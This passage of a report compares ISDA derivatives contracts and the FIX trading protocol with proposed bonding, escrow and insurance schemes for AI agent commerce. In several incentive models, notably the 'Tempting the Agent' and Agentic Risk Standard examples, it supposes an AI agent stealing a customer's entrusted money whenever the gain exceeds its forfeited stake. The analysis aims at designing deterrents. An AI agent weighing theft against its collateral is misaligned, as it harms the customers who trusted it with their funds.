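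The bond therefore deters cheating only if it is large enough. In the earlier example of the $8 job, a seller gained $6 by taking the money and doing nothing, so a $3 bond would leave cheating profitable even if every challenge succeeded. PACT lets the parties set the amount. Even after a successful challenge, the buyer may go uncompensated, because the facilitator uses the bond to cover the challenger's costs and a small reward, then sends the rest to a neutral recipient outside the dispute. An ISDA close-out payment, by contrast, is meant to cover what the innocent party has lost.

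PACT deals directly with subcontracting. A seller that hires another agent becomes the buyer in a second contract, whose deadline cannot be later than that of the main one. If the subcontractor fails, it loses its bond first, and the main seller's bond is at risk if the subcontractor's does not cover the repairs. This gives the main seller a reason to choose subcontractors carefully. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rule that forfeited bonds go to a neutral recipient, since that money cannot then pay for repairs.

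As evidence of reliability, both agents sign a record of each contract that a facilitator has settled, including whether the seller lost its bond. To fake a good history, an agent would have to fund real contracts and pay the fees. But it could still hide its failures by choosing which records to show, unless the other side can find the missing records elsewhere. ISDA's users rely more on financial statements and credit ratings, which help them judge whether a firm can pay but show little about how well it does a particular job.

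Sharma also reverses ISDA's advice on conflicts between words and code. If the written description of a task differs from the test for accepting it, the test prevails. Suppose a buyer asks for an accurate translation but supplies a test that checks only the file format and word count. If the translation passes the test, the seller is owed payment, even if the translation is poor. The rule makes payment predictable and puts the risk of a badly designed test on the buyer.

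PACT's closest equivalent to the Master Agreement is what Sharma calls a contract channel. Two agents that expect to deal repeatedly agree on standing terms and deposit a sum to cover many small contracts. They update a signed balance as they go, and the facilitator pays out the net amount when either agent closes the channel. The deposit secures the payments but also limits them, so a channel suits fixed-price work such as a translation much better than a swap.

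PACT also lacks most of the legal terms in the ISDA form. Its contracts have no field for governing law or choice of courts, and they identify the parties by cryptographic keys, which need not reveal the company behind an agent. Sharma recommends proof that the buyer's agent has authority to act, but does not require it. The draft also has no equivalent of ISDA's terms for events that are nobody's fault, such as a change in the law that makes performance illegal. Companies could add such terms in a separate framework agreement and use PACT for the individual jobs, but the draft offers no standard legal text for this.

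## What makes the promise hold when a firm defaults

No contract can make an insolvent company pay, but the default terms of the ISDA Master Agreement let the other party stop the trades, work out what it has lost and keep any collateral it holds. How well these terms work depends partly on the courts, as the collapse of Lehman Brothers showed.

### From missed payment to single sum

The printed form has eight events of default:

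- failure to pay or deliver
- breach or repudiation of the agreement
- failure of a guarantee or other credit support
- a materially false statement
- default on certain other trades between the same parties
- default on borrowed money
- bankruptcy
- a merger in which the new company does not take on the contract

Some events of default in ISDA contracts give early warning. In one of ISDA's examples, Bank A and Bank B set a threshold of $10 million for defaults on borrowed money. Bank B then misses repayments on loans of $6 million and $5 million from two other banks. The $11 million total exceeds the threshold, so Bank A may end its trades with Bank B even though Bank B has paid Bank A on time. The parties can also name related companies, so that the failure of Bank B's parent counts as a default by Bank B.

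After an event of default, the trades normally end only if the innocent party sends a notice setting an early termination date, at most 20 days ahead. It cannot withdraw the notice. If the other side fixes the problem before the notice arrives, the innocent party loses the right to terminate, but fixing it later does not save the trades. Once the notice takes effect, neither side makes further scheduled payments. The parties can instead choose automatic termination, which ends the trades as soon as certain bankruptcy events occur. This helps in countries where a later notice might be ineffective, but the innocent party may not learn for some time that its trades have ended.

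The innocent party then calculates what it would lose or gain by replacing the trades at current prices. It adds any overdue payments, converts everything into one currency and sends the defaulter a statement of the total, which is payable the same day. The innocent party therefore calculates the total even though it benefits from a high one, and a defaulter who disagrees has to challenge it. If the trades are worth more to the defaulter, the innocent party may have to pay instead.

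### What netting and collateral save

Suppose A has three trades with B, worth $12 million, −$7 million and $3 million to A, when B becomes insolvent. B's unsecured creditors eventually recover 30 per cent of their claims.

Without netting, B's liquidator can demand the $7 million at once. A has to claim its $15 million as an ordinary creditor and may wait years to receive $4.5 million. A therefore pays out $2.5 million more than it gets back, on trades that had a net value to it of $8 million. With netting, A pays nothing, claims $8 million and recovers $2.4 million.

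Now suppose the contract let B leave $3 million unsecured, so B had already given A $5 million in collateral. A keeps that, claims the other $3 million and recovers $0.9 million of it.

| $ million | No netting | Netting | Netting and collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B's estate | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A keeps collateral | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| A claims from the estate | 15.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| A recovers at 30 per cent | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
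| **A's overall position** | **−2.5** | **+2.4** | **+5.9** |

Netting improves A's position by $4.9 million, or 70 per cent of the $7 million it would otherwise have paid. In general, the saving is the smaller of the two gross totals multiplied by the share of their claims that creditors lose, so netting saves nothing if all the trades favour the same side.

The saving comes at the expense of B's other creditors, who would have shared A's $7 million. (Their recovery rate would also fall slightly, which the example leaves out.) Two firms cannot decide by contract how a third firm's claims rank, so A can rely on netting only where national insolvency law allows it.

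### Variation margin and initial margin

The $5 million in the example is variation margin, which covers what the trades are worth now. The parties usually adjust it every day. If A had allowed no unsecured amount, it would have held $8 million and lost nothing at that day's prices.

But A needs time to replace the trades. If their value to A rises from $8 million to $10 million in the days after B's last payment, A is $2 million short. Initial margin is extra collateral to cover such a shortfall. Variation margin goes to whichever side is ahead, but the regulatory rules require both sides to post initial margin, without offsetting the two amounts, because either side could default.

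In its latest margin survey, ISDA (2026) found that the largest derivatives firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against trades outside clearing houses at the end of 2025, up 9.3 per cent in a year. Variation margin made up $1,038.8 billion and initial margin $524.7 billion. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it to both, required another $423.5 billion of initial margin for interest rate and credit default swaps.

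Cash made up 67.6 per cent of the variation margin that firms received but only 1.6 per cent of the initial margin required by regulation. Regulators want initial margin to be safe if the firm receiving it fails, and this is easier to arrange with securities. Cash held at a separate custodian would be safe if the recipient failed, but it would usually be at risk if the custodian failed.

Private agreement explains only part of this collateral, because regulation required $428.8 billion of the initial margin, or 82 per cent. Before the rules, firms exchanged variation margin more often than initial margin, and contracts that called for initial margin often let dealers, which had more bargaining power, collect it from clients without posting any. A similar imbalance remains in agreements outside the rules, under which the surveyed firms collected $95.9 billion of initial margin and posted $30.2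 billion.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Collateral also affects whether a solvent firm chooses to pay. B does at least as well by performing as by breaking its promise if

G ≤ K + pD + v/r

Here G is what B gains from the breach, and K is the collateral A can seize. D is the further damages a court would award, and p is the probability that A wins and collects them. v is the yearly profit B would lose because A stops trading with it, and r is the yearly discount rate. If that profit would have continued indefinitely, it is worth v/r today.

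Take the ten-year swap on which B owes A $9.3 million in present value, and suppose A holds $6 million of collateral. A could sue for the other $3.3 million, with an 80 per cent chance of collecting it. B also expects to earn $100,000 a year from future trades with A, discounted at 6 per cent. In millions of dollars, the right-hand side is

6 + (0.8 × 3.3) + (0.1 ÷ 0.06) = 6 + 2.64 + 1.67 = 10.31

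This total exceeds $9.3 million, so B pays. If B expected no more business with A, the total would be $8.64 million and B would be $660,000 better off defaulting.

Economists have long studied the last term. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that repeat business keeps a seller honest only if the price is far enough above its costs, because a firm that earns no profit on future sales loses nothing when customers leave. *Relational Contracts* (2001) deals with agreements that no outsider can enforce, where K and pD are zero. The future relationship must then be valuable enough to keep both sides from reneging.

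*A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) models contracts enforced by both legal remedies and the threat of ending the relationship. The buyer does not know the seller's costs, and a high-cost seller may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early on and breach later. A swap dealer has a similar difficulty because it can only guess how much a counterparty values its future business, though it knows exactly how much collateral it holds.

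Collateral is also the most dependable term when B is in trouble and likely to default, because reputation and the threat of a lawsuit then lose most of their deterrent effect. A firm that expects to close next month puts little value on next year's profits, and a court judgment against it may be worth only 30 cents on the dollar. With v at zero and expected damages of about $1 million, the right-hand side falls to $7 million.

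*Tempting the Agent* makes a similar comparison for AI agents that put up a stake in proportion to the business they handle. Suppose an agent handles $100 of business for a $10 fee, could steal $60 of it, and would then spend $10 setting itself up again. Ignoring future income and the cost of doing the work, the agent earns $10 if it stays honest and $50 if it steals. A $40 stake would make the two equal if setting the money aside cost nothing. If the agent loses 5 cents in returns on each dollar staked, the stake has to be about $42, because in the model only an agent that stays honest bears this cost.

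The model also complicates the case for relying on reputation, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good record, so there is more to steal.

### Section 2(a)(iii) and the Lehman cases

Under Section 2(a)(iii) of the Master Agreement, firm A has to make its scheduled payments to firm B only if no default by B "has occurred and is continuing". This protects A from paying a firm that may never pay it back. The clause applies even during a grace period, before a missed payment has become a full event of default. B still owes its own payments in the meantime.

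The difficulty arises when A would owe money on termination, because A can choose not to terminate and doesn't have to pay while B remains in default. The law firm Reed Smith (2012) noted that some companies had relied on this in the hope of never paying.

Lehman's failure in September 2008 tested the clause. The technology company Metavante had an interest rate swap with a Lehman subsidiary in New York, guaranteed by the parent company. Interest rates fell, and by May 2009 Metavante had withheld three quarterly payments totalling more than $6 million without terminating the swap. In the bankruptcy court, Metavante argued that the clause excused it from paying and that nothing obliged it to terminate.

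The judge ruled against Metavante in September 2009. US bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from enforcing their contractual rights against a bankrupt company, but it has exceptions, called safe harbours, for ending swaps and netting the results. *Section 2(a)(iii) of the ISDA Master Agreement and Emerging Swaps Jurisprudence*, by Moller, Nolan and Goldwasser, explains that the judge did not think these exceptions covered withholding payment. He also said Metavante was "riding the market", and held that it should have used its right to terminate soon after the bankruptcy and had lost it by waiting a year.

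The English litigation concerned five swaps between Lehman's London subsidiary and industrial companies that used them to hedge. These companies also owed money, withheld it and chose not to terminate the swaps. Lehman's administrators argued that the companies could withhold payment only for a reasonable time.

The High Court rejected that argument in 2010. The judge reasoned that a company whose counterparty has failed no longer has the hedge it bargained for, and that termination might not help if the counterparty cannot pay compensation. Withholding payment is another way to manage the risk. But he also rejected the companies' claim that the 1992 form cancelled each payment permanently if a default existed on its due date. On that reading, he reasoned, a healthy company facing a baseless winding-up petition would lose every payment due to it while the petition was pending. He concluded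 that the clause only suspends payments, but that any still suspended at the swap's end date were cancelled.

ISDA had intervened to argue that the obligation could last beyond that date, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Lomas and Others v JFB Firth Rixson Inc. and Others* (2012), heard with three related appeals. According to Global Insolvency's *English Court of Appeal Upholds ISDA Master Agreement in LBIE Judgment*, the court decided that the suspension can last indefinitely and never extinguishes the debt. The end of the swap does not make the money payable while the default continues. If the innocent party terminates, the suspended sums count towards the close-out amount, according to JD Supra. In 2022 the High Court cited the Court of Appeal's ruling and found that an event of default no longer continued once the counterparty's administration had ended, which made the suspension less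 useful as a way to avoid payment permanently.

The same clause let a company withhold its payments in London but not in New York, though the two courts mostly answered different questions. The English judges interpreted the contract and then decided that it did not break the rule against stripping an insolvent company of its assets. The New York judge held that federal bankruptcy law prevailed whatever the clause meant under state contract law. Clearer drafting might have shortened the English case, but it probably would not have changed the result for Metavante.

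The New York result seems fairer to Lehman's creditors. Under the English reading, a solvent company can wait to see whether the market turns, then terminate only if it would receive money. After the English ruling, the law firm Fieldfisher favoured a time limit, after which the solvent company would have to either terminate or resume its payments. But a fixed deadline could force a company to make a large payment when it has just lost its hedge. Some market participants wanted to let the defaulter terminate instead, which Fieldfisher opposed.

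### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies some of the same methods to work done by AI agents. Its Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is an open-source set of rules for holding and releasing money. The standard uses escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until agreed conditions are met, and underwriting, in which a third party accepts the risk of a loss in return for a premium.

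If a customer risks only the fee, as when an agent writes a report, escrow is enough. A currency trade is harder because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. Hua and colleagues follow a user called Andy, whose assistant agent hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant offers a fee of 50 cents, the other agent asks for $2, and both sign the final terms. Every later step refers to a digital fingerprint of this agreement, so neither side can substitute another version.
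2. The $2 fee goes into escrow.
3. The hired agent asks for the $10. An underwriter offers cover for a premium of 20 cents, provided the agent puts up $1 of collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium and the agent deposits the collateral. If either refuses, the job can go ahead only if Andy expressly accepts the whole risk.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, along with either Andy or the underwriter.
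6. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator checks against the agreement.
7. If the job succeeded, the agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims his loss up to the policy limit, and the agent may forfeit its collateral.

ARS can work alongside the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), adding rules on who pays if an authorised purchase goes wrong. ARS compensates the customer first, whereas Sharma's PACT sends most of a forfeited bond to a neutral recipient.

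Compensating Andy does not by itself deter the agent from stealing. An agent that stole the $10 would forfeit $1 of collateral and come out $9 ahead, compared with $2 for doing the job. The prospect of lawsuits or lost business would have to outweigh that $7 difference. When it doesn't, the underwriter loses $9, and a 20-cent premium covers such losses only if they occur in no more than about 2 per cent of jobs.

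#### A simulated insurance market

Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with a median size of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15 per cent. The underwriter asks for more collateral as its estimate of the risk rises. The basic premium equals the expected loss that the collateral does not cover. If a $100 job has a 10 per cent chance of failure and the agent puts up $40 in collateral, the basic premium is 10 per cent of $60, or $6. The underwriter can add a percentage, called the loading, for its costs and profit.

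Users in the simulation buy cover when they think their expected loss exceeds the premium. Agents accept small collateral demands 90 per cent of the time, but agree to put up the full value of the job only 10 per cent of the time. If an agent refuses, the user goes ahead without cover half the time and otherwise cancels.

With no loading and perfect estimates of risk, users chose cover for 44.6 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412. When the premium was doubled, users covered 12.6 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by only 24 per cent. The underwriter made the most, $9,431, with a loading of 60 per cent. Collateral demands also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, and the number of failures fell by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the premium.

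The fall in losses overstates users' gains because it leaves out the premiums they paid. With no loading, premiums match the underwriter's expected payouts, so users as a group gain mainly from the collateral that failing agents forfeit. The underwriter's $1,412 shortfall is a matter of chance, since its expected profit without a loading is zero under Hua and colleagues' formulas. The shortfall therefore proves less than they suggest, though it still illustrates why an insurer needs a margin for bad luck.

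Errors in judging risk did far more damage. When the underwriter missed every risk, its estimates fell to zero and it provided cover for free. Take-up rose to 82 per cent, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of $67,483. Users' losses fell by up to 91 per cent in this part of the test, but a real insurer would run out of money and stop paying claims. High demand for cover may therefore mean that the underwriter is charging too little.

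The simulation does not test whether ARS makes agents more honest. Each job fails with a set probability, and no agent compares the profit from theft with the collateral it would lose. Failures are also independent, whereas real agents built on the same model could all make the same mistake on the same day, leaving the underwriter with many claims at once.

Each ARS job has its own agreement, escrow and collateral. The standard has no equivalent of close-out netting, so if two companies' agents owe each other money on dozens of jobs, it does not combine the debts into one sum. Separate accounts keep a dispute over one job from holding up the others, but the companies have to tie up more money than they would under a single agreement.

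#### Pricing the risk

Hua and colleagues regard pricing as the main obstacle. They have no failure rates from real use to put into their formulas, and some harms, such as defamation or a breach of privacy, have no agreed price. Co-author Chandler Fang, founder of the start-up T54 Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*) that the paper was a first step. He expects further work on how risk varies between uses.

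Insurers would also need to know a lot about each agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists questions about whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, what it can access and who in the company is responsible for its risks. A standard certificate could cover many of these questions for every job the agent does. Without one, answering them would cost far more than the 20-cent premium on Andy's currency exchange.

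## How FIX turns a trade into a sequence of messages

An ISDA contract governs promises that can last for years, while FIX mostly covers the much shorter period in which an order becomes a trade. FIX gives a fund manager and a broker a shared record of what the fund has ordered and how much the broker has bought. That record is hardest to maintain when each sends a message before receiving the other's.

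### From 184 lines to one format

Bob Lamoureux was director of information at the fund manager Fidelity from 1991 to 1992. In WatersTechnology's *WorldStreet's Lamoureux*, he recalls that Fidelity's trading floor had 184 communications lines running into it, along with racks of proprietary software. Each broker's system could come with its own network and screen, and a typical manager had up to 100 brokers to choose from, according to FIX's executive director, Kaye, in *The story of the FIX trading protocol*.

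In 1992 Fidelity and Salomon Brothers began developing a common format for orders in US shares. Markets Media's *FIX Trading Community Celebrates 30 Years* (2024) credits Lamoureux and Jacques Perold at Fidelity, and Chris Morstatt and Jim Leman at Salomon. Their messages were readable text sent over standard internet protocols. Brokers and exchanges already had their own protocols, and Markets Media's *fix phenomenon* reports that the idea was slow to catch on. The first public version, FIX 2.7, came out in 1994.

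According to FIX Trading Community, the founders invited other firms to improve the format because they saw that it could be useful well beyond their own link. Fidelity had a clear reason to want this, since a private connection to Salomon would have dealt with only one broker out of a hundred. Salomon gave up a possible advantage over other brokers, but it could now reach other clients with the same software. FIX started as a format that two firms had written for their own use. Its beginning was therefore more like that of Google's AP2 than that of the Code of SWAPS, which had no text until ten rival swap dealers agreed.

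### Keeping two computers in step

FIX separates message delivery from business content. The session layer makes sure messages arrive complete and in order, while the application layer contains the orders and trade reports.

FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020) sets out the session rules. One firm's computer opens the connection with a Logon message, which contains identifiers the two firms have agreed on and a heartbeat interval. This interval is the longest time either side may stay silent. The other computer checks the sender's identity and replies with its own Logon. Each side numbers its messages from 1 and tracks the next number it expects to receive.

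Neither side confirms each message at this level, because a gap in the sequence numbers shows that a message was lost. Suppose a broker receives messages 1, 3, 4 and 5 from a fund. It sends a resend request for message 2 and must not act on the later messages until the gap is filled. If message 2 was an order and message 3 a request to cancel it, a broker that ignored the gap would try to cancel an order it had never received.

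The fund's computer resends message 2 under its old number, flagged as a possible duplicate so that the broker does not buy the shares twice. If the price has moved and the fund no longer wants the order, it can instead send a "gap fill", which moves the broker's count past the missing number. Whichever side answers the resend request is responsible for this choice.

A computer with no other message to send transmits a heartbeat before the heartbeat interval runs out. If nothing arrives, the other computer sends a test request, and the reply must repeat the request's reference. With a 30-second interval, a firm would normally wait 36 to 60 seconds for that reply before ending the connection.

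The numbering continues when a connection breaks, so the two computers can reconnect and work out what each has missed. They can also restart the numbering from 1, but FIX Trading Community warns that a broker may then buy more than the fund ordered unless both systems are set up for a reset. The session rules don't specify what happens to unfinished orders when the connection drops, so the firms have to decide whether the broker should cancel them or keep trading.

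### The life of an order

Suppose a fund orders 10,000 shares. The broker replies with an execution report, which either accepts the order, giving it the status "new", or rejects it. Acceptance is provisional, because a trader or an exchange can still reject the order afterwards. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* sets out the later steps. Each execution report gives the reason for the message, the order's current status and the quantities involved. While an order is active,

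open quantity = ordered quantity − executed quantity

If the broker buys 2,000 shares and then another 1,000, the order is "partially filled", with 3,000 executed and 7,000 open. When it buys the remaining 7,000, the order is "filled". If the trading day ends first, the broker reports that the order is "done for day" and the open quantity drops to zero.

To change an order, the fund sends a replace request with a new identifier and the identifier of the order it would replace. The old order stands until the broker confirms the change. Suppose the broker has bought 1,000 shares when the fund asks to raise the order to 12,000, and buys another 100 before it processes the request. The new order then shows 12,000 ordered, 1,100 executed and 10,900 open. If the fund had asked to cut the order to 500, the broker would have reduced it only to 1,100, because it had already bought those shares.

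In Eberhardt and Habiba's hotel example, the paired identifiers would show which version of the offer each message concerned, but not whether the airline had authorised the spending.

### When a cancellation crosses a fill

A fund may try to cancel an order while the broker is completing it. In one FIX Trading Community scenario, the broker has bought 2,000 of 10,000 shares when the fund tries to cancel.

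| Event | Executed | Open | Order status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker has bought 2,000 shares | 2,000 | 8,000 | Partially filled |
| Fund asks to cancel; a report of 3,000 more shares passes the request on the way | 5,000 | 5,000 | Partially filled |
| Broker confirms that it has received the request | 5,000 | 5,000 | Pending cancel |
| Broker buys the last 5,000 shares | 10,000 | 0 | Pending cancel |
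| Broker rejects the request as too late | 10,000 | 0 | Filled |

"Pending cancel" means only that the broker has the cancel request. It takes precedence over "filled", so the status still reads "pending cancel" after the last purchase, even though nothing is left to cancel. A fund can tell that the order is filled from the quantities in the same report, but not from the status alone.

Until the broker gives its final answer, the fund knows only that it has bought at least the executed quantity and at most the quantity it ordered. After the third event in the table, that is between 5,000 and 10,000 shares. If the fund assumed the cancellation had worked and bought 5,000 shares through another broker, it would end up with 15,000. In a second scenario, the broker buys only 1,000 more shares before the cancellation takes effect. Its last report shows 6,000 executed and none open, and the fund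 keeps the 6,000.

In the first scenario, the broker's final message could look like this, with vertical bars in place of the invisible characters that separate the fields:

```
8=FIX.4.4|9=84|35=9|49=BROKER|56=FUND|34=58|
52=20261201-14:30:05|37=A71|11=Y|41=X|39=2|
434=1|102=0|10=104|
```

Each field is a numbered tag, an equals sign and a value. Documents such as Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* list the codes for rejections, and Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists the same codes for an order's status.

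| Tag | Meaning | Value in this message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Version of the session rules | FIX 4.4 |
| 9 | Length of the message body | 84 characters |
| 35 | Type of message | Rejection of a request to cancel or replace |
| 49, 56 | Sender and recipient | The broker and the fund |
| 34 | Sequence number | 58 |
| 52 | Time of sending | 1 December 2026, 14:30:05 UTC |
| 37 | Broker's identifier for the order | A71 |
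| 11 | Identifier of the cancel request | Y |
| 41 | Identifier of the order to be cancelled | X |
| 39 | Status of the order | Filled |
| 434 | Type of request rejected | Cancel |
| 102 | Reason | Too late to cancel |
| 10 | Checksum | 104 |

The checksum helps detect transmission errors. The sender adds up the numerical codes of all the characters before tag 10, divides the total by 256 and records the remainder. If the recipient gets a different remainder, it ignores the message and can identify the gap from the next message's sequence number.

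Once the fund has received this message, both sides have the same record of the order. The record's accuracy still depends on the broker's honesty and on the information the broker received from the exchange, because FIX does not independently prove that a trade took place. A fill is also not always final, because the broker can later send a FIX message that corrects or cancels it.

The purchasing agent described earlier faced a similar race when its employer cut the agent's spending limit during negotiations. With messages like these, the employer could have found out whether the cut arrived before the deal closed.

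### Where the obligation comes from

The fund's duty to pay for its 10,000 shares comes from its agreement with the broker, the exchange's rules and the law, not from FIX. The exchange's rules determine when it may cancel a trade made at an obviously mistaken price, and FIX provides a message for reporting the cancellation. CME Group's *AutoCert+ CME STP FIX Recovery* (2025), a manual for testing FIX connections to the Chicago exchange operator, states that the exchanges' official rules override the manual.

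The law can also determine what a message must contain. Since January 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for certain decisions. The German derivatives exchange Eurex wrote this duty into its own rulebook, according to its *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*. A firm that leaves the FIX fields for this information blank breaks the law and the exchange's rules, but not the protocol.

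FIX checks identity more thoroughly than authority. The Logon identifies the firm, and an optional field can identify a trader or department, but the session rules don't establish whether the trader was allowed to buy 10,000 shares. AP2's signed mandates do cover authority.

### Rules of engagement and local variants

Two firms that both use FIX still have to settle many details, which they do in "rules of engagement", a document that describes how a particular firm or exchange uses the protocol. It might specify how far the two computers' clocks may differ, whether either side can restart the message numbering, and how long a firm should wait before repeating an unanswered order. The repeated order gets a new sequence number, so the recipient's trading software, not the session layer, has to recognise it as a duplicate.

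In practice, the larger party often sets the terms. Cboe's *Logon Message Fields* allows a heartbeat interval of 5 to 300 seconds, and Cboe adjusts any request outside that range. Interactive Brokers' *Introduction* requires clients to go through an integration process led by the broker's engineers.

Firms also invent tags for information that the standard leaves out or that they prefer to handle differently. In Saxo's *FIX Trading API*, for instance, tag 12121 concerns trading outside normal hours. To show that an algorithm made a decision, a reply in *Difference between PartyRole values*, a discussion on FIX's forum, recommends code 22 in the standard tag 2376, while CQG's *MiFID II attributes* describes a custom tag, 20247, in which 1 means an algorithm and 0 a human. CQG, a trading software company, converts its clients' values into those each exchange expects. The standard itself also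 has overlaps. Mitchell (2017), in *OrderAttributeType and reserved PartyID Short Code values*, asked why FIX offered two ways to mark an order as algorithmic.

These variants bring back some of the work that FIX was meant to remove, because a fund has to learn each broker's version. According to Global Trading's *FIX targets ‘machine-usable’ execution tags for AI agents*, one investment firm took six months to translate its brokers' tags into a form that an AI agent could use reliably. Rebecca Healey, who co-chairs FIX's AI working group, said that people in the business know a tag can mean different things at different brokers, but that a model built without that knowledge quickly fails. FIX has a format, Orchestra, for writing rules of engagement that computers can read. If brokers published complete and accurate rules in this format, an agent could avoid much of this translation.

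Fund managers have occasionally forced brokers to use FIX tags consistently. Tags 29, 30 and 851 show whether the broker traded for the client or on its own account, where the trade took place, and whether it added to the orders waiting there or traded against them. A co-chair of one of FIX's investment management groups told Global Trading that brokers adopted the three tags widely only after clients refused to send orders to brokers that didn't supply them. The clients had the kind of leverage that dealers had over the ISDA contract, because brokers compete for their orders.

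#### Certification tests

An exchange usually tests a firm's software before the firm can trade with real money. One test in CME Group's *User Help System* requires the firm to log on, ask for reports of its trades, answer a test request and fill a gap in the message numbers. The London Stock Exchange Group requires anyone connecting software to its live services to be certified, and ASX (2026), the Australian exchange operator, has rules on when a firm must repeat its tests.

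The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) supports this practice by calling for tests of whether an investment firm's systems communicate and interact properly. The tests catch software that mishandles a resend request, for instance, but a firm can pass them and still have a reckless trading strategy or too little money to settle its trades.

Test messages can cause harm if a live system treats them as real orders. FIX therefore has a tag that marks a session as a test, and the FIX Trading Community warns that firms may lose money if they don't check this tag against the environment they are connected to.

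### Who controls the standard

The FIX Trading Community operates through a UK company, FIX Protocol Ltd. Its *Corporate Governance* explains that a trust owns the assets under a deed requiring the protocol to remain open and royalty-free permanently. Firms can therefore use FIX without joining, although members' fees support the work.

Members have more say over changes. FIX Trading Community's *Committees* describes a Global Steering Committee made up of the co-chairs of the other committees. They come from banks such as UBS and Goldman Sachs, fund managers such as BlackRock and Capital Group, and exchanges, software companies and consultancies. Fund managers also have their own committee. Non-member firms can normally take part in a new working group for two months or four meetings, whichever comes first, and then have to become members or leave. A group's chairs can invite individual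 experts to stay.

A working group identifies what the protocol lacks and writes a proposal. The Global Technical Committee gives preliminary approval, publishes the proposal for anyone to comment on, and revises it before releasing the final text. Approved changes come out as numbered extension packs, such as pack 301 on securities lending, which FIX Trading Community (2026) announced in February. Firms can stay on older versions, though a large client or exchange may leave them little choice but to upgrade. Adopting a FIX change is mainly a software decision compared with signing an ISDA contract.

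#### The FAST patent suit

FIX's text messages are bulky for data feeds that report thousands of price changes a second. FAST, short for FIX Adapted for Streaming, compresses them by leaving out what the recipient can work out. Suppose message 71 reports 200 shares of a company at $50, and message 72 reports 300 shares of the same company at the same price. FAST can omit the company and price from message 72 because they have not changed, and the message number because it has gone up by one. It sends the new quantity with a short map showing which fields are missing. Both computers already hold a template for rebuilding the message.

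CME had applied for a patent on a small part of this method. CME promised not to sue firms for using that part in financial services. Under FIX Trading Community's *FPL's Intellectual Property in Standards Agreement*, firms that are neither members nor affiliates have to sign a form to get this protection, and a user can lose it by challenging the patent in court or suing CME over related patents. The promise doesn't cover anyone else's patents.

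This last gap turned out to matter. *RealTime Hits Exchanges Over Data Compression IP* (Russ, 2009) reported that Realtime Data sued CME, Nasdaq, NYSE Euronext and two other exchange operators in July 2009, alleging that they had infringed its data compression patents. Realtime Data also sued banks and market data suppliers. Its patents covered systems that identify the type of data, choose a suitable compression method and attach a label identifying that method.

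The defendants won. A New York court found in 2012 that FAST did not work this way, partly because its messages do not include the templates and its map shows how to treat a field rather than what type of data it contains. The United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld that decision in *Realtime Data, LLC v. Morgan Stanley* (2014), four and a half years after the first suits.

By then the litigation had sidelined FAST and FIX had begun working on a replacement, according to WatersTechnology's *FIX Unites Market Data, High-Performance Working Groups*. The lawsuit may not have been the only cause. When US exchanges decided to phase FAST out, they said faster networks had made compression less necessary, though WatersTechnology's *Exchanges, Opra to Ditch FAST Protocol* cites sources who said fear of the suit was growing. FIX now also offers Simple Binary Encoding, which saves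 processing time more than bandwidth and has become an international standard.

The dispute also prompted complaints about how FIX was run. In *FIX/FAST patents*, a software developer named Javier asked other users whether FAST was free of royalties. FIX's office replied that no court had found that any of the patents asserted in the litigation covered FAST. John Harris, another user, accused the organisation of ignoring his earlier warnings about the litigation. He also claimed that the trustees could end the trust or dispose of the protocol, which would make "in perpetuity" a weaker promise than it sounds. A participant who had opposed the creation of the trust defended its purpose and said the steering committee had blocked every attempt to charge for FIX. Harris said he would stop using the protocol if he could do so without losing valued business relationships. His position illustrates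 Awrey's network effects, which can keep users on a standard even when it is free.

### Tags and tests for algorithms and AI agents

FIX already lets firms record that a machine made a decision, but the record is fairly crude. Eurex uses code 22 for an algorithm and 24 for a natural person, so code 22 covers both a simple program that splits a large order into small ones and an AI agent that chose the strategy. Under the legal format for order records, the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, an investment firm leaves the investment decision field blank if no person or algorithm inside the firm made the decision. If a client's AI agent decided to buy the shares, this field in the broker's record would not show it.

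FIX Trading Community's *Algorithmic Trading & AI* describes more detailed tags, which are now part of the published standard. An execution report can identify the algorithm that produced a trade, the certificate showing that it had passed its tests, and the configuration in use if the firm was running a trial. These tags could help a firm trace a bad trade to a particular version of its software. Firms may still leave them blank, though, and the history of tags 29, 30 and 851 suggests that large clients or regulators may have to require them.

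The FIX Trading Community has also tried to make the tests more consistent. In the spring of 2026 it sought comments on further messages for testing algorithms and guidance on using them (*PUBLIC COMMENT PERIOD*). It released the guidance in June, according to Mondo Visione's *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification* (2026). Under its *FIX Algorithm Testing & Certification Recommended Practices* (2026), a certificate should define the algorithm, list the tests and report the results against pass/fail targets. Standard messages can start and stop the tests, so that systems from different suppliers can take part in the same run.

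A certificate of this kind is most informative about software that behaves the same way each time. Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, who works on algorithmic trading and contributes to a FIX working group, told Global Trading that language models do not behave this consistently, and suggested making them answer in a strictly defined format. This would stop an agent from sending a malformed order, but not a well-formed order for the wrong quantity. She would start with a single agent that reads a client's order and its tags, matches them to the firm's trading strategies and proposes one.

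| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Person-or-algorithm flag | Who or what made a decision inside the firm | In use; EU law has required it since January 2018 |
| Tags 29, 30 and 851 | How and where a trade took place | In wide use |
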